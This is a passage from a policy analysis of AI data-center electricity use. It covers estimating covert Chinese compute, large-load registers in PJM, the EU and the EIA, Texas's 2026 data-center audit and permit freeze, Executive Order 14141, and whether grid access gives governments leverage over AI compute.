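Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with around 3,500 for Rubin chips. Epoch AI's forecast for Building 6 implies an even lower ratio than in Horinger's existing buildings. A covert cluster of 100,000 H100e would need about 210 MW of IT power with Huawei's chips but only 28 MW with Rubin. Export controls that keep the best chips out of China also make Chinese clusters easier to find, unless the owner can get smuggled chips.

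### Beyond Horinger

The analysis worked well for Horinger, but Huawei had publicized the site, and local officials are proud of the area. Streetlights there carry the slogan "China's Cloud Valley", according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). Officials said the zone had 62 data center projects at various stages and about 146,000 petaflops of AI computing already installed (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second).

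If officials counted 8-bit operations, their total would be less than Epoch AI's estimate of 160,000 petaflops for Huawei's site alone. They more likely counted 16-bit operations, which would put Huawei's site at roughly 55% of the total. Once analysts work out the units, official totals like this can help them check an estimate for a known site, but not locate an unknown one.

The evidence for other Chinese sites is weaker. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger data center, also in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100e and 221 MW of IT power. Epoch AI says the chips there are only "possibly" ByteDance's. Reports about two other developers have even less support. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that a job advertisement hinted at a DeepSeek data center in the same city. Tom's Hardware's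 *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* attributes the claim that Z.ai has completed a 1 GW data center to one unnamed source.

Some openly announced Chinese sites have features that would make a covert site hard to recognize. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* describes a campus in Ulanqab that the energy company Envision is building for two unnamed internet companies. Envision wants its own wind farms to provide more than 60% of the electricity for the first two phases, which will need 240 MW. If that power doesn't pass through a grid meter, grid records would show less than 40% of those phases' use. The cooling system has no conventional central chillers, so an analyst looking for rows of them would miss the campus.

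China's total computing shows roughly how much remains to be found. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.8 million of these are in China. A reader's comment on the article cites a government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. In 16-bit terms, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, surprisingly close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China. Huawei's Horinger site and VNET's in Ulanqab together have 204,000 H100e, or about 11% of those chips. Most of the rest are presumably in ordinary data centers that nobody has tried to hide, but an outsider couldn't easily prove that.

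For countries with few public records, chip sellers' disclosures can partly make up for buyers' missing filings. Nvidia and AMD publish sales figures, so ChinaTalk could estimate China's legal purchases of foreign chips within a fairly narrow range, 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. The high end of that range is about 1.4 times the low end, compared with seven times for smuggled chips.

The largest part of ChinaTalk's total, about 1 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), is computing that Chinese companies can use remotely in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. A company that wanted to train a model secretly might not need a hidden cluster. It could rent part of a large, openly announced data center in Malaysia, and satellite images or electricity records would show the building but not who was renting it.

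## Could governments keep a register of large AI sites from electricity data?

Any register would miss covert clusters, but most large AI sites operate openly, and their electricity suppliers know how much power they draw. Officials in the US and the EU have started to collect such data to plan grids and save energy. An AI regulator would want to know whether they are collecting the right data on the right sites.

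### PJM's Large Load Registry

Until October 2026, the grid operator PJM had no list of the large customers in its region. PJM has no interconnection queue for loads. For its yearly forecast, it relies on the companies that supply electricity to report large loads, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). FERC approved a registry on 9 October, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, and the registry started three days later.

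Utilities, not data centers, report to the registry. According to the American Public Power Association, a large load has a peak of at least 50 MW at a single site, which may have several grid connections within a one-mile radius. The definition covers factories as well as data centers, and existing sites as well as new ones.

The 50 MW threshold comes from the August 2026 filing in which PJM (2026) proposed the registry. It is easy to confuse with another 50 MW threshold. According to the National Law Review, FERC accepted that one in June, and it concerns how much load a customer can offset with on-site generation when PJM calculates transmission charges. Neither threshold is related to AI. In feedback that PJM (2026) collected on the transmission-charge rule, one commenter objected that 50 MW had no precise technical basis and suggested 100 to 200 MW.

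PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) lists the main fields as size, location, in-service date, backup generation and fuel type. T&D World adds the ramp schedule, which shows how fast a site's load is expected to grow. An AI regulator could use these fields to find large sites and see how much power each would have in a year or two, without searching for permits county by county.

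It is less clear what the public will see. PJM promises in its *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) to release relevant information as far as confidentiality rules permit. The fact sheet mentions only states, utilities and regulators. The American Public Power Association says the public will get locations and load requirements, also subject to confidentiality. These statements would allow either a useful map or a single regional total.

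The registry may soon matter more to the customers in it. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM's November proposal would use the registry as a baseline for current service and study any increase above it. A site with a high baseline could grow without a new study, so some customers will want their existing load to look high. PJM says in its filing that the registry relies on information provided by others.

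Geography also limits its coverage of AI. Of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's November ranking, only New Carlisle is in PJM's region. New Carlisle has about a quarter of the five sites' combined IT power.

### The EU's reporting scheme

The EU has a much lower threshold. Its Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, covers data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, except those used only for defense or civil protection. That can power about 200 Rubin GPUs, or 1,800 H100e, so hardly any site that matters for AI would fall below the threshold.

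Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 sets out what operators must send to a European database each year. The first reports were due in September 2024. The fields include:

- the data center's name, owner, operator, location and opening date
- installed IT power and floor area
- yearly electricity use, for the whole site and for the IT equipment alone
- water use, waste heat, cooling temperatures and renewable energy
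- server and storage capacity, and the volume of data traffic

The EU data are better than PJM's for finding IT power because EU operators report it directly. PJM records the load on the grid, so an analyst has to guess the PUE to get IT power. The EU's yearly figures also give the average load. For example, a site with 100 MW of installed IT power whose IT equipment used 600 GWh in a year ran at about 68% of capacity.

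None of the fields identifies AI, however. The server capacity figure uses a performance rating from the EU's rules on efficient servers, which suits conventional processors better than GPUs. Data traffic might help a little, since a training cluster exchanges less data with the outside world per megawatt than a video service does. But a chatbot's text also takes up very little bandwidth, so traffic would separate AI from streaming better than it would separate training from inference.

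The European Commission's first technical report on the scheme, from 2025, shows that well under half of the expected data centers had reported. An AI regulator could not assume that those that hadn't reported were small or ordinary.

The public sees even less, because the delegated regulation treats individual database entries as confidential and the Commission publishes only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The directive does require operators to publish information about their sites unless it is a trade secret, but someone researching a single campus in Ireland or Sweden would learn more from its planning application.

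### What the US Energy Information Administration is asking

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has so far only tested a data center survey. In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced three pilot studies. It used web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state, and interviews in northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data center in the region. The questions cover energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics and servers.

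A company with ten data centers could therefore answer about a small one and leave out the AI campus. It could also decline to answer, because the pilots' general clearance requires participation to be voluntary, as EIA explained in an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren.

In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), Warren and Senator Josh Hawley urged the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) to require yearly reports from data centers and other large electricity users. EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied that the agency planned to develop a mandatory survey after public notice and comment.

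*Information is Power* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for Congress to order EIA to set up standardized, mandatory reporting. The group notes that estimates of the energy used by a single chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. Better electricity totals for each site would not narrow that range without data on what the servers were doing.

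### The 2024 cryptocurrency survey

EIA's caution follows its experience with cryptocurrency mines. In early 2024, it wanted to know how much electricity they used, but its own estimate ranged from 0.6% to 2.3% of US consumption, too wide to be much use to grid planners.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people normally has to publish its plan, take comments for 60 days and then another 30, and get approval from the White House budget office. An agency can use an emergency procedure if the delay would probably cause public harm. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) did so in January 2024, arguing that a sharp rise in the price of bitcoin would encourage more mining and that recent cold weather had strained the grid. The budget office approved the request within days. In February, EIA began a compulsory survey of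 about 80 mining companies, with penalties for those that didn't answer.

Riot Platforms, a large bitcoin miner, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued on 22 February in federal court in Waco, Texas. They argued that bitcoin mining posed no emergency and that EIA had denied the public a chance to comment. The judge temporarily blocked the survey the next day, finding that they were likely to win. The two sides settled on 1 March, about five weeks after the emergency request. EIA dropped the emergency survey and agreed to destroy any answers it had received and start again with the ordinary comment process.

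The case did not decide whether the government can compel a company to report its electricity use, because the dispute was about procedure and ended before a full ruling. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 lets EIA demand information from major energy consumers, and a gigawatt data center is clearly one. But a regulator cannot count on getting answers within weeks of an AI incident, because a court may not accept that the growth of an industry is an emergency. The act is also a weaker basis for questions less related to energy. EIA could safely use it to ask how many megawatt-hours a site used, but asking whose model the site was training would probably require a new law.

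### Which sites would a threshold catch?

No public list covers every AI site, so the effect of a threshold can only be estimated roughly. Suppose the world's AI chips need 43 GW of facility power (the middle of the 35 to 50 GW calculated earlier), the largest site has 1,250 MW and the smallest 1 MW. Suppose also that small sites outnumber large ones in proportion, so that sites of 10 to 20 MW together have as much power as sites of 100 to 200 MW. Then, for a threshold of T megawatts:

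Share of AI power above T = ln(1,250 ÷ T) ÷ ln(1,250)

Number of sites above T = 6,030 × (1/T − 1/1,250)

The 6,030 is 43,000 MW divided by ln(1,250). The ranges in the table come from assuming the smallest sites have 0.1 MW or 5 MW instead of 1 MW.

| Threshold (facility power) | AI sites caught worldwide | Share of AI power | Largest Rubin site missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 600 (450–770) | 68% (51–87%) | 29,000 H100e |
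| 50 MW | 120 (90–150) | 45% (34–58%) | 147,000 H100e |
| 100 MW | 55 (40–70) | 35% (27–46%) | 295,000 H100e |
| 500 MW | 7 (5–9) | 13% (10–17%) | 1.5 million H100e |

The model fits the little evidence there is. Its 96 largest sites have 43% of AI power, and Epoch AI estimates that the 96 sites in its database have 45% of AI computing. The model predicts seven sites with more than 500 MW of facility power, and all five sites at the top of Epoch AI's ranking exceed that level. This is only a rough check, because Epoch AI's 96 sites are not necessarily the largest, and the model's figure is a share of power, not computing. The biggest sites tend to be new and to have newer chips, so their share of computing is probably somewhat higher than their share of power.

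Lowering the threshold from 50 MW to 10 MW would cover five times as many AI sites but only 50% more AI power. It would also bring in many ordinary data centers, paper mills and chemical plants. A 500 MW threshold would be easy to administer but would miss almost 90% of AI power.

A 50 MW threshold looks like a reasonable place to start, but it would miss some sites capable of very large computations. A site just below it with Rubin chips, running for 90 days at 30% utilization with 8-bit numbers, could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the estimate for Grok 3. Under PJM's definition, an owner could also build several such sites more than a mile apart and register none of them. It would help to require any company with more than, say, 100 MW of total AI capacity to list all its sites above 1 MW. Satellites struggle to find data centers below 10 MW, but that would matter less if inspectors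 had a list to start from.

### What would make it an AI register?

None of these collections records which chips are installed, who uses them, or for what. The missing fields are fairly easy to name:

1. the number and model of AI chips in each building, with installation dates
2. the company that controls the chips, and any tenant with a large share of them
3. the share of computing used for training, and the size of the largest single job
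4. any other sites that work on the same training runs
5. total facility power, including power generated on site

The first field would improve estimates the most, because chip generation is their largest source of error. The second would show changes of tenant like the one at Colossus 1. The fifth would cover off-grid campuses like Stargate Frontier, which a register filled in by utilities would miss.

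Adding these columns to PJM's registry wouldn't work, because utilities don't have the information to fill them in. The building's operator knows who the tenant is, and the tenant knows which chips it uses and what jobs they run. If the tenant rents the chips out by the hour, only its customers know the jobs in detail. An AI register would need reports from at least two companies for a leased site.

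Electricity data would then be useful for checking what companies declare. Suppose a company declares 20,000 B200s. At 2.09 kW each and a peak PUE of 1.2, they need about 50 MW. If the utility's records show a peak of 100 MW, the company would need to explain the difference. The check fails when an owner swaps old chips for new ones on the same connection, because the meter would read the same. Inspectors would have to look at the chips or their invoices.

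### Trade secrets, physical security and mission creep

Companies treat their power plans as commercially sensitive, with some reason. A rival could use a ramp schedule to estimate when a developer will be able to train its next model, and a chip count to estimate how large that model could be. When Texas asked developers for permission to publish basic facts from its audit, hardly any agreed. The usual solution is to show regulators the individual entries and publish only the totals, as the EU does. This protects the companies, but it also prevents anyone outside the government from spotting false entries, and outsiders have found many errors in official and company figures. Publishing each entry after a year or two would be a better compromise, since a chip count would have lost much of its commercial value by then.

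The security objection to a register is that attackers could use it to choose targets. Losing many data centers at once can disturb the grid far away, as it did in July 2026, so an attacker who knew which sites to hit could do damage well beyond them. Most of the locations are already public, though, in air permits and Epoch AI's database. The objection is much stronger for fields like backup fuel and the settings that decide when a site disconnects, which grid operators need and an AI regulator doesn't. A confidential database that combined locations, chips and tenants would itself be worth stealing, and the proposals for registers don't adequately address this risk.

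Mission creep is the hardest of the three to answer. FERC approved PJM's registry to help run a power grid. If an AI regulator used the registry, data centers would have a new reason to understate their load or generate their own power, and the grid operator would have worse information. Statistical agencies have a similar problem, since companies answer frankly partly because they trust that their answers won't be used against them. EIA's planned survey is already under this kind of pressure, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) wants the survey's results to help check whether technology companies pay their fair share of utility costs.

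The best reply is to keep the data collections separate. A legislature could give the AI regulator only a list of sites above a threshold, with names and addresses, and a separate legal power to question the sites' operators about chips, tenants and training. The grid operator would keep its other data, and a court could judge the regulator's questions under the law written for them. This would take longer than using an existing register and would need a law that Congress has not passed.

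## Has access to power been used to control data centers or AI?

Since 2019, governments have repeatedly used access to power to control data centers, mostly to protect the grid, water supplies and household budgets. Only one of the measures in the table set conditions on AI models, and it lasted about six months. A government can use a register to find large sites, but to make their owners do something it also needs a penalty for refusing. Denying electricity can be that penalty, because a data center is worth very little without it.

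| Measure | Authority used | Condition | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas audit, August 2026 | Governor's letter to the utility regulator and ERCOT | Answer the audit or lose the grid connection | Reliable grid, water, lower costs for residents | 95% of projects answered |
| Texas permit freeze, September 2026 | Governor's letter to the environmental agency | No permits until the audits finish | The same | Some permits got through; freeze ended by 16 November |
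| Texas Senate Bill 6, 2025 | State law | Large new customers accept being cut off in an emergency | Fewer blackouts for everyone else | In force |
| PJM's curtailment plan, 2026 | Grid operator's rules, subject to FERC approval | Bring new power supply or accept curtailment | Enough power plants for the region | FERC rejected it |
| Executive Order 14141, January 2025 | Leases of federal land | Security standards and model evaluations | National security, AI leadership | Revoked in July 2025 |
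| Irish connection policy, 2021 | Regulator's direction to the grid companies | Priority for sites that bring generation or can cut their use | Secure electricity supply | Few new connections around Dublin |

### The Texas audit

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, was running for reelection in 2026 while rural communities were objecting to new data centers. In June, to limit household bills, he told the state's utility regulator to make data centers pay for the electrical infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). In July his office announced that the developer Diode had dropped a project in Henderson County because it fell short of his directives and of community expectations (*East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards*, 2026). This is the governor's account,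 and Diode may also have had commercial reasons.

The stronger measure came on 3 August. In a letter to the heads of the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, Abbott (2026) ordered an audit of every data center in the interconnection process before any more could move forward. A project that failed to comply "must be denied connection to the Texas grid". He wanted five kinds of information from each one:

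- tax breaks and other public money, received or expected
- yearly and peak electricity use, and progress on any on-site generation
- yearly and peak water use, the source of the water, and the type of cooling
- measures to limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors
- the owners and anyone else with a controlling interest

Abbott cited no law as his authority for the pause. He mentioned the state's General Appropriations Act only because some data centers had ignored a survey of water and power use under it. He didn't mention artificial intelligence in the letter. An AI regulator would find the items on ownership and on-site generation useful, but Abbott asked nothing about tenants, chips or models.

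Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) describes ERCOT's plan for carrying out the letter. ERCOT would send mandatory questions to every large load in Batch Zero, its first combined study of large customers. A project that didn't answer, or gave materially false information, would lose its place in the study. ERCOT would also question projects between 25 and 75 MW, which are too small for Batch Zero. These projects had requested about 8,766 MW in total, so there must be between 117 and 350 of them.

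The penalty for most projects was therefore delay. A project excluded from Batch Zero could probably apply for a later batch, but it might lose a tenant while it waited.

### Did the threat produce more disclosure?

As few as 28% of data centers answered an earlier mandatory state survey of water use, which did not carry this threat, according to The Texas Tribune's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026). In the audit, 433 of the 465 projects (93%) had replied by 5 November, and 95% had replied by early December.

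The comparison is imperfect because the two surveys asked different questions and were aimed at different groups. The water survey was meant to cover data centers that already use water, while the audit covers projects seeking a grid connection. The difference in who was surveyed probably explains much of the result. A developer in the queue could lose its chance at a connection, but the owner of a working data center already has power, and Linklaters, a law firm, notes that the August order did not affect operating sites.

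Companies volunteer little without a threat. When ERCOT asked for permission to publish their answers, only six projects agreed. KEDT reports that Chad Seely, a senior vice president at ERCOT, would not let developers choose which answers to release. ERCOT plans to publish the answers it has permission to release in January. It had not published the audit's overall findings by 3 December, but they are due on 10 December, and the Public Utility Commission plans to discuss them a week later.

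The audit also delayed the engineering work. ERCOT missed a 7 August deadline for telling projects whether they had a place in Batch Zero and paused the study. It expected the checks to take several months but less than nine. It did not move the April 2027 deadline for the study's results, though it said it might have to. Gibson Dunn argued in August that the directive was "not a moratorium", since its purpose was to check compliance and collect information, but the effect on developers waiting to connect was similar to that of a moratorium.

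### The September permit freeze

The audit ordered in August couldn't delay a campus with its own gas plant and no grid connection, because such a campus doesn't need ERCOT's approval. On 21 September, Abbott told the state environmental agency, TCEQ, to issue no permits for data center projects until ERCOT and the state's water planners had finished their audits. The Texas Tribune reports that the new order seemed to be aimed at these self-powered sites. The order also applied to the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's region.

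The freeze covered more than gas turbines. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Abbott Directs TCEQ to Freeze All Data Center Permits* lists permits for backup generators, cooling wastewater, construction stormwater and surface water use. Without these permits, even a project with a signed power contract couldn't build or operate. BIC Magazine's *Texas Governor Abbott directs TCEQ to halt data center permits* reports that Abbott also wanted data centers to cover all their electrical infrastructure costs, lower residential bills and be located away from neighbors. He gave TCEQ until 19 October to report on its compliance.

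On that day, the agency's interim director told Abbott that it had paused permits "directly supporting data centers". Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes many of the projects, published a list of exceptions to the pause the same day. *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that the list included at least six new stormwater permits, which a developer needs before clearing and grading a large site. Texas Public Radio's *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits* (2026) reports that the group counted at least 16 permits of all kinds.

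The agency and the governor's press secretary first denied that any permits had gone out. Within two days, TCEQ had suspended stormwater permits, shut down its automated filing system and told applicants to submit paper forms so that staff could check whether each project was a data center. It suspended 17 construction approvals in all, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026).

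The automated system had evidently approved applications without anyone checking what the building was for. A government that wants to freeze AI sites would first have to identify the data centers, which is difficult because land clearing looks the same for a warehouse as for a data center, and developers often apply under code names or through subsidiaries. Singling out the ones used for AI would be harder still, because the agency would have to know what kind of computing each applicant planned.

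The gas projects were a separate dispute. Within days of Abbott's order, TCEQ mailed preliminary approvals for three gas plants meant to supply data centers, according to a report by Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance. Kern reports that the governor's press secretary replied, "No permits have been approved." The two statements could both be true, since a preliminary approval comes before the final permit. But the agency had kept processing applications, so those projects would have lost less time than the word "freeze" suggests.

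### How the freeze ended

Abbott lost the election on 3 November to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted that he would lift the freeze as soon as voting was over. Ten days later his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect nearby communities. TCEQ was issuing permits again by 16 November, eight weeks after the order.

TCEQ resumed environmental permitting for data centers after ERCOT had collected the answers but before it had finished the audit. Abbott had told TCEQ to wait until ERCOT "completes its review", and community effects were only one of several subjects he had asked about, according to KRWG's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). He had also wanted TCEQ to use the findings in its decisions. Public Citizen called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign.

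Cleanview estimates that in the first week TCEQ approved about 5 GW of new on-site gas plants for data centers, equal to about a quarter of the facility power of all 96 AI sites in Epoch AI's worldwide database. The approvals included the larger permit for OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus. Construction there was already well under way, and a freeze on new permits didn't stop work that earlier permits allowed.

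Eight weeks is a short delay for a site that takes one to three and a half years to reach a gigawatt. The freeze probably mattered most to projects about to start construction. It may also matter to others if lenders now think Texas could impose another freeze.

### What the next governor can do

Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027, has promised to stop all new data center approvals until the Legislature passes protections for residents. The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026) quotes her explaining that data centers had moved into mostly rural communities with "no rules and laws to protect Texans". According to Mesa, she wants the new laws to provide for union labor, proof that households won't pay more for power or water, an end to subsidies, a say for communities, and a ban on nondisclosure agreements. The ban would help outside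 analysts, who often can't find out who is behind a project.

As governor, she can replace Abbott's directives on her first day and choose who chairs the utility commission and TCEQ. She can nominate new commissioners only as seats become vacant, and the state Senate must confirm them. She has said she can't stop data centers that already have permits. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) adds that the length of the pause will depend on negotiations in the Legislature and the extent of her legal powers.

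The Legislature convenes on 12 January 2027 for a 140-day session ending on 31 May, and bills it passes would generally take effect on 1 September. *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, an Energy News Beat blog post, describes one proposal, Senate Bill 338, which a majority of senators support. It would set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax breaks. If Hinojosa's pause started in January and lasted until those rules took effect, it would last more than seven months, about four times as long as Abbott's permit freeze.

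Announcing the pause months in advance gives developers a reason to hurry, because they have nine weeks between the restart and her inauguration to get permits that she can't withdraw. Cleanview expects TCEQ to approve another 4 to 8 GW of on-site gas in that time. The upper figure depends on a 16 December vote on a plant that Chevron wants to build for Microsoft. According to Kern, the plant would have a capacity of 2.67 GW and no grid connection.

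Local governments have less power than the state. A county judge told reporters that Texas counties can't impose a moratorium without the state's permission, according to Kern. Hill County tried to, but reversed itself after a developer threatened a multimillion-dollar lawsuit.

### Cutting off a site that is already connected

The audit and the freeze affected projects that were not yet running. Senate Bill 6, the 2025 Texas law that also introduced study fees and deposits, gives the state some control over sites once they are running. Its disclosure and curtailment duties apply to loads of 75 MW or more. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke calls the law the foundation for the tighter oversight that followed.

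The curtailment rules deal with electricity shortages. When supply falls so low that the whole grid could collapse, ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect customers, a step called load shedding. The law requires large loads that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during load shedding. Earlier in an emergency, ERCOT can direct sites with enough backup generation to run on their generators or reduce their use. ERCOT must also set up a service that pays large customers who volunteer to cut demand before an emergency begins.

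The rules show AI regulators that a state can require a remote off switch as a condition of connecting to the grid. But the law allows officials to use the switch only during a power shortage, so they couldn't use it just because a company was training a dangerous model. Cutting grid power would also have a limited effect on computing, since generators can keep the chips running and training can resume after an outage.

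### Where federal authority ends

The grid operator PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, sought similar authority over data centers because it was short of power plants. It proposed that large electricity users either bring matching new generation, which it called "bring your own new capacity", or take an interim service under which PJM could cut back their electricity.

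FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026 because, according to Howland, the curtailment rules intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. The Federal Power Act, the 1935 law that gives FERC its powers, leaves retail service to the states. A data center that buys electricity from its local utility is a retail customer, so deciding when to cut its power is largely up to the state. The act also bans undue discrimination, so a rule that cuts off a new data center but spares an older customer with the same effect on the grid needs a good justification.

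FERC approved PJM's registry the same day, so PJM could collect information about its large customers but could not use its proposed rules to curtail them.

A federal agency that wanted to restrict AI through the grid would face the same limit. It could study large loads, set terms for transmission service and require grid operators to keep records, but it would probably need a new act of Congress or the cooperation of each state to withhold power from a particular customer. In most of Texas, FERC has little authority even over transmission.

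### Executive Order 14141

The clearest attempt to connect power and AI safety was Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It relied on federal land, directing the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find at least three sites suitable for "frontier AI data centers" and lease them to private developers through a competition. The government would help with permits and grid connections so that the sites could be running by the end of 2027.

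The order defined a frontier AI data center as one that could produce a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art. The definition set no megawatt threshold, so it wouldn't go out of date as chips improved, but someone would have to judge how much computing a leading model needs.

In return for the land, developers had to bring enough new clean power to match the site's needs and pay construction workers the prevailing local wage. They also had to follow security standards for the building, its networks and its supply chain, and work with the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main body for testing AI models, on evaluating the models at the site. Texas imposed neither of these last two conditions. The order would have let the government examine a developer's models as well as its water and power use.

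The terms bound only companies that chose federal land. A developer who disliked them could build on private land instead, as xAI had done in Memphis, so the government's leverage depended on how much advantage a federal site offered. In early 2025 that advantage could have been large, because waiting for a grid connection was the main obstacle to building quickly, but the government had not shown that it could deliver power any sooner.

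On 23 July 2025, before any developer had the chance to build under these terms, President Trump revoked the order with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The new order still offered federal land for data centers but did not require model evaluations. The next day, the Department of Energy named four of its own sites for AI projects, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

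Trump's order used a threshold in megawatts to help decide which projects got faster permits. A data center project qualified if it needed more than 100 MW of new load for AI. Texas instead uses a threshold of 75 MW to decide which customers face extra duties.

### Moratoriums and their reasons

New York went further than Texas. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul issued what Mesa describes as the country's first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. Lawmakers in more than a dozen other states considered similar limits. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and every result except the one in Harwood, North Dakota, favored restrictions or opposed development.

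Supporters of these measures mostly talk about higher electricity bills, noise, water use, pollution from gas generators and the small number of permanent jobs. The Texas proposals, including Hinojosa's, focus on the same concerns, as do the companies' replies. According to Texas Standard, OpenAI responded to Abbott by promising to pay for its own infrastructure, support new sources of electricity and use little water. Neither side had brought up what OpenAI would do with the computing.

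In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal bill for a national moratorium on new AI data centers. It would stop construction until Congress passed safeguards on AI, including its safety and effects on workers, as well as on electricity prices and the environment. Congress has not passed the bill, and the Trump administration treats data center construction as a national priority.

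A moratorium aimed at AI risk could need different rules from one aimed at water use or noise. A water or noise moratorium can sensibly exempt a small site, or one that recycles its water and sits far from houses, but those exemptions would do nothing about AI risk. A ban on new buildings also leaves existing sites running, and their owners can install newer, more efficient chips on the same power supply. To address AI risk, a moratorium would therefore have to cover chip replacements too, which none of the state measures described here was designed to do.

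Public opinion doesn't clearly separate concerns about AI from objections to local data centers. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two. A Gallup survey in March found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. Some of them may worry about AI in general and others only about living near a data center. A politician who wanted to pause data centers because of AI risk could probably find support, but the local objections would be easier to write into a permit.

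### Ireland and Singapore

Ireland has set conditions on data centers' access to the grid for longer than any US state. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office. In November 2021, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, the national energy regulator, told the grid companies to judge data center applications by whether the site was in a part of the grid already short of capacity, whether it could bring its own generation or storage, and whether it could reduce its use on request. Dublin's grid was short of capacity, and the national grid operator said it didn't expect to connect new data centers there until about 2028. Some developers turned to the gas network instead, as developers later did in Texas.

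In December 2025, the regulator replaced this policy with firmer rules. New data centers must provide generation or storage that matches their demand, and most of their yearly electricity must come from new renewable projects in Ireland. These conditions are stricter than Abbott's, but they are still about electricity, so a developer could meet all of them without telling the regulator which models it would train.

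Singapore used its control over new data centers to choose among companies. It stopped approving them in 2019 because of their electricity use, then reopened in 2022 with a competition for a small amount of capacity. In 2023, the government picked four applicants and gave them about 80 MW in total. Efficiency was one of the main criteria. Of these governments, Singapore came closest to deciding who would get to compute. A government could in principle add safety criteria to such a competition.

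But demand moved to Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, which became one of the fastest-growing data center markets in Asia. DayOne's Nusajaya campus there has almost six times the capacity that Singapore awarded to all four winners combined. DayOne began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese company and one of those winners.

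## Does electricity offer control that chips and cloud services do not?

A government that wanted to control AI could regulate chips by tracking who buys them, restricting exports, or requiring hardware that stops working without a license. It could also regulate cloud companies, which rent out computing, by making them identify their large customers and turn some away, similar to the know-your-customer checks that banks follow. Controls on electricity are worth adding only if they would reveal or stop something that the chip and cloud rules would not.

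### A site cannot move

Substations and cooling plants stay in place, so an inspector who has found them once can return. Smugglers, however, can carry chips across a border, and cloud customers can switch providers.

But an owner who can't move the building could still move the computing, by trucking the chips to another site or continuing the training run elsewhere over a network. The new site would also need power, and by the rough model in the section on registers, only about seven AI sites in the world exceed 500 MW. A company with one or two large sites would struggle to replace one. Amazon or Google could spread the work over many smaller sites, but this would displace other customers or projects.

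Timing is a bigger problem. A government can most easily refuse a connection before construction, but that is also when the developer can most easily go elsewhere. When Singapore restricted new data centers, for example, demand moved to Johor. Once the site is running, the developer is stuck, but to use its control the government would have to shut down a working business with contracts and customers.

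### Plans appear before the chips

A request to connect to the grid usually comes more than a year before a large site is finished, while a chip may go into service only about three months after its sale. Buyers may order chips well before the sale, but usually only the buyer and seller know about the order. A cloud company may learn of a training run only when the customer signs a contract.

The earliest power records are also the least reliable, as the Texas queue shows. But a regulator could wait for a signed utility contract and a deposit and still have time to act before a large site opens.

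On-site gas generation can shorten the warning from power records to about four months, as it did at xAI's Memphis site. That would be about the same notice as chip sales give, and a regulator who waited for a grid connection request might not learn of the site until it was already running.

### Other organizations hold the information

A regulator who relies on an AI company's own reports can't easily tell if they are false. But the utility measures a site's load for billing, and the state environmental agency has a list of the site's generators. The company would have to mislead all three to hide the site's size.

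Utilities, however, earn money from new customers and often sign nondisclosure agreements to attract them. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that the federal government ban these agreements in utility and grid-operator proceedings. If a ban isn't possible, it recommends denying preferential rates or places in the interconnection queue to developers who use them. That would use grid access to force disclosure, although the institute's neighboring recommendation is about who pays for transmission lines, not about AI models.

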